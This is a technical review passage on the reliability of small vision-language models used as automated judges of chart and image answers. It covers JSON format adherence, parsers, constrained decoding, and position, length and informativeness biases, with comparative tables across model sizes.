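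LLaVA-Critic-7B had achieved 99.7% format adherence in the chart study. The newer benchmark used different prompt wording, JSON field names and languages, so the results do not show which change caused the drop. In the chart study, many other judges that had kept to the format on other tasks stopped doing so when asked which of two answers followed detailed instructions better. Format adherence on one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of adherence on another.

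### Two criteria in one prompt

The most extreme example comes from an attempt to make judging more efficient. Grading an answer for both factual correctness and informativeness normally takes two prompts, and the judge has to process the chart each time. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges*, Laskar and colleagues put both criteria into one prompt. The judge had to return an array (a list in square brackets) of two JSON objects, each with a verdict or score, an explanation and a "type" field naming the criterion. The OpenCQA grading task was otherwise the same as before.

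| Judge | Format adherence, one criterion | Format adherence, two criteria | Agreement, one criterion | Agreement, two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 81.10% | 44.29% | 49.54% | 22.16% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision (3.8B) | 79.99% | 92.28% | 47.00% | 46.74% |
| XGen-MM (3.8B) | 96.33% | 85.54% | 66.88% | 44.07% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 97.78% | 74.98% | 66.74% | 40.62% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 94.01% | 34.88% | 64.59% | 17.63% |
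| LLaVA-Next-7B | 98.57% | 2.29% | 72.13% | 0.93% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 99.57% | 0.00% | 76.78% | 0.00% |

The two judges with the best agreement on single criteria became the two worst with two criteria. LLaVA-Critic-7B produced no readable replies, and its error distance in pointwise grading was 5.00, the maximum penalty. Phi-3.5-Vision went from the lowest adherence with one criterion to the highest with two.

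Laskar and colleagues report that the 70B version of LLaVA-Critic also failed to follow the two-criteria instruction and made similar mistakes. They suggest that the LLaVA models' training data contained no judgments on several criteria at once. The 86.60% adherence of ChartJudge-2B, a version of Qwen2-VL-2B that the team trained on multi-criteria prompts, fits this explanation. Critic training cannot be the whole cause, because LLaVA-Next-7B had no critic training and failed almost as completely.

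Within the Qwen2-VL family, the 7B model lost 23 points of adherence and the 2B model lost 37. A larger model from the same family may therefore handle an unfamiliar format better, but family mattered more than size in this experiment.

Besides the number of criteria, two other differences could each have added to the failures. The earlier chart study's OpenCQA prompts included an instruction to return only JSON "without any additional text", which the published two-criteria prompts omit. Laskar and colleagues also capped replies at 300 tokens, a limit that two long explanations could exceed.

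The published examples of failed replies vary a great deal in how much a program could recover:

- LLaVA-Critic-7B wrote both verdicts as a list of JSON objects, but put the list inside a code block and added a paragraph of explanation after it.
- LLaVA-Next-7B wrote two correct JSON objects one after the other, without the brackets and comma that would have made them an array.
- InternLM-XComposer-7B wrote the name of the criterion inside the explanation instead of in its own field.
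- Qwen2-VL-2B wrote one entry for each answer instead of one for each criterion. It labelled both "informativeness" and never chose a winner.

A less strict parser could have read the verdicts in the two LLaVA replies, so LLaVA-Critic's 0% is partly due to the parser's strictness. The Qwen reply doesn't contain a verdict.

Formatting errors do not explain the whole drop in agreement. Among readable replies, estimated agreement for every judge from Qwen2-VL-2B to InternLM-XComposer-7B in the table was 50% to 54% with two criteria, compared with 59% to 69% with one. Most of the drop was in agreement on factual correctness. Some of it may come from replies that were valid JSON but lacked one of the two verdicts, since Qwen2-VL-7B labelled both of its entries "informativeness".

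### Tolerant parsers and retries

The easiest fix is a parser that accepts more than one form of reply. In a test of text-only judges, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON object somewhere in their replies, but only a few consistently returned the object alone. A parser that searches the reply for JSON would therefore show little difference between small and large judges in this test, while one that accepts only pure JSON would reject many usable verdicts.

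*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small text judges, goes further with a parser that tries six rules in order. It first looks for a verdict in a box, then for one in bold, then for phrases such as "verdict:". If the other rules fail, it takes the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. This is risky because it would apparently count "not correct" as a positive verdict.

A misread reply is harder to notice than an unreadable one. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), an audit found that the extraction program took the first answer tag in a reply instead of the last. Some models had quoted the prompt before answering, so the program extracted the quotation instead of the answer. The error affected more than 7,500 scored rows. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes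 judges that returned syntactically valid but empty JSON, which a simple check of format adherence would count as a success.

Another option is to retry, which works if the failures are random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes a case where they mostly were. Gemini-2.5-Pro, grading text answers, produced unreadable replies about 24% of the time, often because it repeated itself until it hit a limit of 4,096 tokens. Ayyagari had given the model the smallest possible reasoning budget, which probably caused the repetition. This is also evidence that large commercial judges can make format errors under unfavourable settings. Over ten runs with the answers in one order, 79 of 80 items received at least one readable verdict, and the other failed all ten times. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of failure, ten failures in a row would have odds of less than one in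 a million, so the failures were not entirely random.

Small models often fail in the same way every time. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five text models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks with structured output, such as extracting prices from a receipt. The failures persisted across three temperatures (settings that control randomness) and three samples at each. Retries would help little with such errors and would probably not have helped LLaVA-Critic-7B with the two-criteria prompt.

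### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a judge is about to name the winner and gives "A" a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.10, and all other tokens together 0.60. Constrained decoding permits only A and B, so *Z* is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The judge will always name a winner, but A is still three times as likely as B. If B is the better answer, constrained decoding has probably turned a format error into a wrong judgment.

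Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this procedure cannot lower expected accuracy if the prompt, the output format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the format permits the correct answer. This is because the procedure only ever divides the correct answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1. In their experiments with eleven text models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding. Like the chart study, they count a correct answer in an unreadable form as wrong, so some of the benefit comes from better formatting by definition. The proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which can help or hurt.

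Chavan's results show what this means for small models. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 100% of the outputs had the required structure, and with constraints all of them did. The accuracy of the content improved too, but not completely:

| Text model | Content accuracy, ordinary decoding | Content accuracy, constrained decoding (XGrammar) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.771 | 0.986 |
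| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The constrained 1B model easily beat the unconstrained 3B model. Much of the improvement came from preventing errors such as writing a price as text instead of a number. One task, however, required both a web search and an email, and Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search under every decoding method. The required format allowed a list with a single item, so the constraint could not prevent this error. Llama-3.2-1B did include the email when constrained with XGrammar, but the message consisted of the numbers 1 to 5. With only 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's result by about 7 points, so small differences in the table mean little.

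For a judge with two criteria, the format could require one entry for factual correctness and one for informativeness. That would rule out the duplicate labels that the Qwen2-VL models produced, though the judge could still get either verdict wrong. An efficient program can enforce the format with little slowdown. XGrammar slowed most of the five models Chavan tested by less than 4%, while Outlines, an alternative, slowed four of them by 9% to 13%.

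Ayyagari got almost no unreadable replies after he enforced a fixed JSON structure. A judge can still repeat itself inside the explanation until it reaches the token limit, so a constraint does not guarantee a complete reply. The structure in this study placed the explanation before the verdict. The prompt in *Lost in Translation* listed the winner first, and a judge that follows this order gives its verdict before writing any reasons.

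### Whether a required format makes the verdict worse

Asking for a format can also affect the quality of the answer. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that language models reasoned less accurately under format restrictions, and that stricter formats generally lowered accuracy more. Later work attributes most of this loss to the prompt. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models and found that accuracy fell in most open models when the prompt requested structured output, with or without constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

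This loss of accuracy may depend on the model's ability. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the same structured prompt can be harmless for a strong model and severely harmful for a weaker one. The required format could therefore make a small judge less accurate even when all its replies are readable. The division by format adherence would not distinguish this loss from poor judgment. *The Format Tax* recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely before formatting its answer.

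These studies used text, and the evidence for images is more limited. *SO-Bench* (2025) used about 1,200 image tasks to compare ordinary instructions with commercial providers' own tools for enforcing a format. With the tools, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini followed the format slightly more often but tended to fill in the fields less accurately. GPT-5 and Gemini models generally did better with ordinary instructions. These results do not contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because a provider's tool may change more than the set of permitted tokens.

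Correct formatting is a weaker sign of correct content when the input is an image. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all models could write valid JSON, but the best accuracy for the values inside it was 83.0% with text inputs and 67.2% with images.

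## Position bias

A judge has position bias when its verdict depends on the order of the two answers in the prompt. In the chart study, for example, LLaVA-Critic-7B compared two captions for a chart of hospital beds and preferred whichever came first. Researchers use the term "position bias" for at least three measures of this dependence. These measures can rank the same judges differently, so a figure for position bias means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

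### Three measures of position bias

All three measures require the judge to grade each pair twice, once in each order.

- The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers a different answer after the swap.
- The agreement gap is the difference between the judge's agreement with the reference verdicts in one order and in the other.
- The lean is the distance from 0.5 of the probability that the first answer wins, counted over both orders.

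A judge that always picks the first answer has a flip rate of 100%, because its preference changes on every pair when the order is reversed, and a lean of 0.5, the maximum. Its agreement gap depends on the test set. If the better answer comes first in a share *g* of the pairs in the original order, the judge is right on *g* of the pairs in that order and 1 − *g* in the reverse order, so the gap is |2*g* − 1|. The gap is 60 points when *g* is 80%, but zero when *g* is 50%, even though the judge's position bias is as strong as possible in both cases.

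A second imaginary judge tosses a coin for every verdict. It changes its preference on half of the pairs when the order is swapped, so the flip rate alone would make it look heavily biased, even though it favours neither position.

| | Always picks the first answer | Tosses a coin (expected values) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 50% |
| Lean | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agreement gap if *g* is 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
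| Agreement gap if *g* is 80% | 60 points | 0 points |
| Agreement, average of both orders | 50% | 50% |

Real judges are mixtures. If a judge never declares a tie, each pair falls into one of four groups: the judge picks the better answer both times, the worse answer both times, the first answer both times, or the second answer both times. Call the shares of the last two groups *F* and *S*. Then:

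- flip rate = *F* + *S*
- lean = |*F* − *S*| / 2
- agreement gap = |2*g* − 1| × |*F* − *S*|

The last formula assumes that the better answer comes first equally often in both groups. The *F* pairs then add *Fg* to agreement in the original order and *F*(1 − *g*) in the reverse order, a difference of *F*(2*g* − 1). The *S* pairs add −*S*(2*g* − 1) to the difference, and the other two groups add nothing to it.

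The flip rate counts every verdict that depends on order, while the other two measures count only what remains after preferences for the first and second positions cancel out. A judge with *F* and *S* both at 20% has a flip rate of 40% and a lean of zero.

Judges with a position bias often prefer the second answer. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined text judges on SummEval, a collection of graded summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent pairs. It chose the second answer in both orders on 794 of them and the first answer in both orders on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs, and its preferences were more evenly divided, with 68 for the second answer and 38 for the first.

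The direction of the bias can also change with the question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated several political science studies with language models. One model had similar flip rates in two studies (8.8% and 8.5%), but it leaned towards the second statement in one and had almost no lean in the other.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses a version of the agreement gap that does not depend on *g*. It compares how often the judge is right when the better answer comes first and when it comes second. A judge that always picks the first answer would therefore have a gap of 100 points on any test set. But a preference for the first answer on some pairs can still cancel out a preference for the second on others. When a 7B text judge graded answers in Swahili, the gap was only 8 points, although the verdict stayed the same on just 48% of pairs when the answers were swapped, about the rate expected from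 tossing a coin. The test was small, with 100 pairs per language made from 10 original answers.

### Flip rates in the chart study

Laskar and colleagues reported flip rates for ten of the judges in the chart study. In the study's only comparison within a family, Qwen2-VL's rate fell from 71.9% at 2B to 35.8% at 7B, the lowest of the ten.

Some of the 2B model's flips may not come from position bias. The judge could declare a tie, and a judge choosing at random among the three verdicts would flip on two thirds of the pairs, close to the 2B model's rate. Unreadable replies could also have contributed. The 2B model's format adherence was 78.9%, so if its failures were independent, about 38% of pairs would have had at least one unreadable reply. Counting those pairs as flips would have raised the flip rate considerably.

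Models of similar size differed almost as much as the two Qwen2-VL models did. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, flip rates ranged from 35.8% for Qwen2-VL to 77.0% for LLaVA-Next-7B, with LLaVA-Critic-7B at 39.6%. XGen-MM, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the highest rate of all, 79.2%.

These rates cast doubt on two of the study's best agreement figures. When a judge changes its verdict on a pair, it can match the reference in at most one of the two orders. Its average agreement over both orders therefore cannot exceed 100% minus half its flip rate. That limit is 60.4% for XGen-MM, whose reported agreement was 72.6%, and 61.5% for LLaVA-Next-7B, whose reported agreement was 75.4%.

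If the agreement figures and flip rates cover the same pairs, the agreement figures cannot be averages over both orders, and neither judge can have agreed with more than about 48% of the verdicts in the reverse order. XGen-MM looked like an unusually good small judge in that study, but much of its advantage may have come from a favourable order.

Training a small judge for the task does not necessarily make it less dependent on order. For ChartJudge-2B, the fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-2B, Laskar and colleagues report only the average of length bias and position bias, which rose from 63.5% to 79.5% after fine-tuning. This does not show whether position bias rose, because it would have fallen to 59% if length bias had reached 100%.

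### Agreement gaps by model size

*Lost in Translation* covers more sizes but reports a different measure, the agreement gap. The table shows the gap Laskar and colleagues found for each judge, averaged over 25 languages. The middle column shows the estimated agreement in each order, calculated from the gap and the judge's average agreement, assuming the gap has the same direction in every language.

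| Judge | Gap on M-VL-RewardBench (points) | Agreement in the worse and the better order (estimate) | Gap on M-OpenCQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 18.12 | 45%, 63% | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36.36 | 44%, 80% | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.49 | 61%, 63% | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.58 | 66%, 72% | 1.28 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 30.60 | 35%, 65% | 6.20 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 55.90 | 26%, 82% | 5.87 |
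| InternVL3.5-4B | 38.45 | 36%, 74% | 2.17 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 22.92 | 41%, 64% | 1.76 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5.35 | 56%, 61% | 2.34 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.94 | 28%, 41% | 1.19 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.07 | 38%, 46% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.24 | 41%, 49% | 1.47 |

On M-VL-RewardBench, the largest model in each family had a smaller gap than the smallest, but the gap did not shrink steadily. In Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, it rose and then fell. The smallest models in these two families may have had smaller gaps than the mid-sized ones because their verdicts were closer to random, and a judge that picks at random has no gap. InternVL3.5-1B, for instance, agreed with exactly half of the verdicts. In Gemma-3, the gap shrank from 4B to 12B and then stayed level.

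Position bias does not disappear at the same size in every model family. Qwen3-VL had almost no position bias at 8B, while InternVL3.5 still had a gap of 23 points at that size. Mistral's Pixtral-12B had a gap of 40.56 points. The mixture-of-experts Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B had a gap of 9.00 points, far smaller than the dense 4B model's.

Average agreement doesn't show much of the position bias. Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B had almost the same average agreement, but the gap between the two orders was 36 points for the 4B model and 2 points for the 8B. Testing in only one order could reverse the ranking by size. In its better order, the 4B model agreed with about 80% of the verdicts, more than the 32B model in either order. InternVL3.5-2B reached about 82% in its better order, close to GPT-5's average of 81.3%, but only about 26% in the other.

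Under the formula above, the gap cannot be larger than |2*g* − 1|, so InternVL3.5-2B's gap of 55.9 points implies that the better answer was in the same position in at least 78% of M-VL-RewardBench pairs. This imbalance makes the gaps larger than they would be on a more balanced set, but the judges can still be compared because they all saw the same pairs.

Many verdicts can flip even when the gap is small. Qwen3-VL-32B's gap of 5.58 points and average agreement of 68.8% are consistent with a flip rate anywhere from about 6% to 62%. The evidence that larger models have less directional bias on M-VL-RewardBench is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their individual verdicts are stable.

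### Small gaps on the chart questions

On M-OpenCQA, every gap was between 0.9 and 6.2 points, even for judges with very large gaps on the general questions. The judges may have been less affected by position on charts, or the better answer may have come first in about half of the pairs, which would hide a preference for one position. *Lost in Translation* does not report how often the better answer came first.

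InternVL3.5-2B's gap fell from 55.9 points to 5.9. If its preference for one position was at least as strong on charts as on general questions, the better answer must have come first in roughly 45% to 55% of the chart pairs. That is plausible because all the answers come from the same two models. If neither model was much better than the other, even always showing the same model's answer first would produce a fairly even split.

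The older chart study supports this explanation. Its judges graded answers that the same two models gave to OpenCQA questions, among other chart tasks. Their flip rates were 36% to 79%, so order can affect verdicts on this kind of material. But the judges were older and could declare ties, so newer models may flip less.

Balance cannot fully explain the smaller gaps on charts. If the judges' position preferences were equally strong on both test sets, all the gaps should have shrunk by about the same factor. But Qwen3-VL-4B's gap was 40 times smaller on charts, while InternVL3.5-1B's was only five times smaller.

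Chance accounts for some of this variation. Each language has about 1,200 chart pairs, and a judge that flips on 40% of them but favors neither position would still show an average absolute gap of about 1.5 points. Many of the gaps on M-OpenCQA are near that level, so differences between them are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

Balanced positions probably explain much of why the gaps on M-OpenCQA are small, but only flip rates could confirm this. Until someone publishes them, the small gaps do not show that a small judge is safe to use on charts when it sees the answers in only one order.

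### Position bias in other languages

Position bias was worse in other languages than in English. On M-VL-RewardBench, the average gap across the Qwen3-VL judges was 11.03 points in English and 14.44 in the other languages. The gap rose from 5.11 to 9.95 points for Gemma-3 and from 15.79 to 31.18 for InternVL3.5. The test used translations of the same pairs, so a different balance of positions probably didn't cause the increase.

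Those averages combine models of all sizes, but there is some evidence that the gap varies less between languages for larger models. Its standard deviation across languages fell from 7.3 points for Qwen3-VL-2B to 2.0 for the 32B model, and from 11.7 points for InternVL3.5-1B to 3.8 for the 14B model. Gemma-3's fell from 4.3 to 2.6. A larger judge's position bias in one language therefore better predicts its bias in another.

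### Text judges and repeatable verdicts

Some of the best recent evidence on position bias comes from models that judge text. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026. They measured lean on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chat answers, judged by human experts. The lean was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the highest measured.

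Norman and colleagues conclude that small and cheap judges tend to have the most position bias. Their results only weakly support an effect of size itself, because the sizes of most of the commercial models are secret and Qwen 3 8B was the only judge known to be that small. There were also major exceptions, such as DeepSeek V3.2, which is much larger than Qwen 3 8B but had the third-highest position bias, 0.094.

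The choice of measure can affect which of two related models looks better. GPT-5.4-mini had a lean of 0.013, against 0.083 for GPT-5.4, but it flipped more often, on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs against 11.4%. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, the flip rate was 19.6% for the mini model and 10.5% for GPT-5.4. The mini model's flips apparently went in both directions and cancelled out.

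Harder questions made many judges less stable. Flip rates rose from 18.9% on MT-Bench to 36.7% on JudgeBench for Qwen 3 8B, and from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flip rates fell to about 2% on that benchmark. This is perhaps because order matters most when a judge cannot tell which answer is better. If so, a small judge could be stable on easy pairs and unstable on difficult ones.

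The lean figures do not quite fit the flip rates. Without ties, lean cannot exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B has a lean of 0.192 on MT-Bench, where half its flip rate is 0.095. Ties may explain the discrepancy. If a judge with no preference for either position calls 20% of the pairs ties, the first answer wins only 40% of the time, which looks like a lean of 0.10. The ranking by lean may therefore partly reflect how often each judge declares a tie.

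A judge that gives the same verdict every time can seem reliable and still have a strong position bias. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison several times in the same order and calculated test–retest reliability, where 1 means perfect repetition. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest in the study, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.988. These two judges also had the strongest position bias, a combination the researchers call the consistency–bias paradox.

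At a temperature of 0, a model given the same prompt usually produces the same verdict, so any effect of answer order recurs too. Repeating the prompt therefore tests for random variation but not for dependence on order, which requires swapping the answers. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer would have perfect test–retest reliability.

Judges of images show the same pattern. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, asked five multimodal judges to compare edited versions of the same picture. Repeating the question reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of the verdicts, while swapping the order of the images reversed up to 60.9%.

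A model may also show position bias on multiple-choice questions, favouring option A or option D regardless of its content. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias much weaker in larger text models. But choosing an answer is a different task from grading two answers, and the study does not test whether a model uses an image.

### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and average the verdicts. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. If the prompt always lists model X's answer before model Y's, X wins every pair. Judging each pair in both orders gives X exactly half of the verdicts, so the judge's preference no longer helps either model.

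Putting the answers in random order achieves the same result on average with one call per pair. This matters for benchmarks that always put the better answer in the same place. Norman and colleagues report that the standard data loader for RewardBench, a benchmark of text judges, lists every better answer first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. They shuffled the order for each pair instead. But random order cannot show which verdicts depend on the order, because the judge sees each pair only once.

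Judging in both orders doubles the number of calls, and the judge may have to process the image twice. Assuming two operations per parameter, running a 4B judge twice takes about as much computation as running an 8B judge once. On M-VL-RewardBench, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 61.9% over both orders, while the 8B model reached about 61% in its worse order. The 8B model therefore does about as well for the same computation, though it needs more memory.

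A developer who knew in advance which pairs to judge twice could run fewer judgments. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), simple classifiers predicted flips from a judge's internal activations during the first verdict, for all four judges tested. This method requires access to the activations, which running an open model gives the developer.

Averaging over both orders does not make the judge better at telling good answers from bad. When a judge changes its preferred answer after the order is swapped, it is right once and wrong once, so the pair adds half a point to agreement, the same as a coin toss would on average. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore still scores 50%. Qwen3-VL-4B's 61.9% is the average of about 44% in one order and 80% in the other.

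A stricter method accepts a verdict only when the judge gives the same one in both orders. This can make a judge look more accurate because it leaves out the pairs on which the judge flips. Suppose Qwen3-VL-4B flipped on 36.4% of pairs, the lowest rate that its agreement gap allows if every reply contains a verdict. It would then have given the same verdict twice on the other 63.6% and been right on 43.7% of all pairs, so its accepted verdicts would be 68.7% accurate. That matches the 32B model's average agreement, but more than a third of the pairs have no verdict. Deciding those pairs by coin toss brings the 4B model's accuracy back to 61.9%.

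The remaining pairs are also likely to be easier, so 68.7% would not be a fair estimate for the whole set. Many more pairs can be lost than in this example, since at the highest reversal rate Huang and colleagues found, 60.9%, only 39.1% would keep a verdict.

If a judge's average agreement is below 50%, discarding the pairs on which its verdict flips when the answers are swapped lowers its measured accuracy. The judge is right in one of the two orders on each discarded pair, so removing these pairs leaves a larger share of mistakes. Gemma-3-12B agreed with 42.0% of the verdicts on M-VL-RewardBench. If it flipped on 40% of the pairs, only 37% of its remaining verdicts would be correct.

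Discarding pairs can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose a judge compares X and Y on 100 pairs, prefers X in both orders on 40, prefers Y in both orders on 20, and flips on the other 40. X's win rate is 60% if each flip counts as half a win for each model, but 67% if the flips are dropped. A report should therefore include the number of discarded pairs.

Some researchers compare judges by counting a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both presentation orders. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls this measure consistent accuracy, and *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) uses it on VL-RewardBench under the name pair accuracy. A judge that always picks the first response scores 0%, and one that picks at random scores 25%, although both agree with the correct answer 50% of the time on average.

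*Lost in Translation* does not report consistent accuracy, which is how often a judge is right in both orders, but this cannot exceed the judge's accuracy in its worse order. The upper limit is therefore about 44% for Qwen3-VL-4B, 61% for the 8B model and 66% for the 32B model. Going from 4B to 8B raised this limit by 17 points but raised average agreement by only 0.3 points.

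## Preference for long or detailed answers and neglect of the image

A judge has length bias when it tends to prefer longer answers even when they are not better. A judge that usually picks the longer answer is not necessarily biased, because longer answers are often better: they cover more of the question. So a test of length bias has to look at the pairs in which the longer answer is worse.

### Length bias among wrong verdicts

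In the chart study, Laskar and colleagues checked whether a judge's wrong choices were related to answer length. Qwen2-VL's length bias fell from 55.1 at 2B to 21.5 at 7B, where lower is better. LLaVA-Critic-7B had the best agreement in the study but also the highest length bias, at 76.4.

On MM-JudgeBench, by contrast, Laskar and colleagues found more length bias in larger judges, meaning a preference for an answer that is longer but wrong. Averaged over general and chart questions, length bias was 42.93 for Qwen3-VL-2B and 52.32 for the 32B model. It also rose from the smallest to the largest model in the InternVL3.5 and Gemma-3 families.

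These figures cannot be shares of all pairs. On M-OpenCQA, Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with 67.4% of the verdicts and had a length bias of 65.38, which together come to more than 100%. The most natural reading is that length bias is a share of the wrong verdicts, so the 32B model chose the longer answer in about two thirds of its mistakes. Multiplying this share by the error rate gives the share of all pairs on which a judge wrongly chose the longer answer:

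| Judge on M-OpenCQA | Wrong verdicts | Length bias | Wrongly chose the longer answer (estimate) | Other mistakes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 43.8% | 51.75 | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.3% | 63.82 | 23.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.5% | 64.55 | 22.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.6% | 65.38 | 21.3% | 11.3% |

On charts, the 32B Qwen3-VL judge wrongly chose the longer answer slightly less often than the 2B judge did, and it made about half as many other mistakes. Its length bias is higher only because the other mistakes fell much more. By the same calculation, both kinds of mistake became less common on M-VL-RewardBench, where wrong choices of the longer answer fell from 15.6% of pairs at 2B to 12.2% at 32B.

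The chart study's figures change in the same way. Based on each judge's average agreement, LLaVA-Critic-7B wrongly chose the longer answer on about 16% of pairs, Qwen2-VL-2B on 40% and Qwen2-VL-7B on 8%. LLaVA-Critic-7B has the highest length bias of the three but makes this mistake less than half as often as Qwen2-VL-2B.

Unreadable replies can distort the comparison further, because they count as wrong without being a choice of the longer answer. If 10% of Qwen3-VL-2B's replies on M-VL-RewardBench were unreadable and the measure includes them, leaving them out would raise the model's length bias from 34.1 to about 43.7, above the 32B model's 39.3.

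Measured length bias also depends on the test set. When a judge that guesses at random makes a mistake, it picks the longer answer as often as the longer answer is the worse one in the set. The three judges with 1 or 2 billion parameters had length biases of 50 to 52 on M-OpenCQA and 34 to 37 on M-VL-RewardBench. These judges are close to guessing, so the difference may come mostly from the answer pairs in each set.

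Length bias could also mean the error rate on pairs whose longer answer is worse. In that case, the 32B model would really favour long answers on charts more than the 2B model does. Publishing separate accuracy figures for pairs whose longer answer is worse and pairs whose longer answer is better would show which meaning is right.

### Accuracy gaps and padded answers

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better, minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. Random guessing gives a score of 0, and always picking the longer answer gives 100. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B scored 26.7, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, an open model less than a tenth of the size, scored 25.8. GPT-4o scored 32.9 and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 9.9.

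To vary length without changing content, Lee and colleagues added redundant sentences to the answers for 200 samples from MM-JudgeBias. Five judges then chose between the original and padded versions, presented in both orders. Padding swayed the judges even more than a change of order did, and some strongly favoured the padded answers.

Recent text judges seem less affected, at least in one test. Norman and colleagues found a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, although they warn against generalising from a single prompt and measure. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) found much larger effects when one answer in a pair was a padded version of the other. Three of its five text judges preferred the padded answers, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44, while a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter ones. When the shorter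 answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one. A judge with a small length bias on one test may therefore still favour padded answers on another.

### Detail that helps and detail that misleads

A judge can also prefer an answer because it contains more detail, whatever its length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* calls an answer informative when it adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. Informativeness bias is the tendency to prefer such an answer even when the image contradicts it.

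In one example, the question asks for the name of the park in a photograph. One answer explains that the name is not visible, while the other gives an invented name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, correctly replied that the photograph does not show the name. The researchers found other cases like this, but examples alone cannot show how often a judge overlooks an error it can recognise.

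To measure the bias, they first asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative. They gave it the question and both answers but not the image, and told it to ignore correctness. On 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, it agreed with human annotators 91% and 94% of the time.

These labels divide the pairs into two groups. In the first, the answer that people preferred is also the more detailed one, so detail helps the judge. In the second, people preferred the less detailed answer, so detail misleads. The measure is:

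informativeness bias = accuracy where detail helps − accuracy where detail misleads

The table shows the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which contains 7,756 pairs:

| Judge | All pairs | Detail helps | Detail misleads | Informativeness bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
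| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

LLaVA-1.6-34B had a bias of 60.2 points, the highest reported. All the judges in the table did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. The models come from different families, so they differ in more than size, but the results give no sign that larger models are less biased toward detailed answers, and the 90B model was more biased than the 8B one.

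Phi-4-multimodal, a small model from Microsoft, had by far the lowest bias among the open models. Compared with the 90B model, it was about 10 points more accurate where detail misleads and 14 points less accurate where detail helps. A judge that guessed at random would have no informativeness bias, so low bias is a good sign only when accuracy is high in both groups.

The more detailed answer is the worse one in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs, so the judges score higher than they would on a balanced set. If half the pairs were of this kind, accuracy would be about 56% for the 90B model and about 57% for the 8B model. When the researchers resampled the benchmark to balance it, accuracy fell to around 55%.

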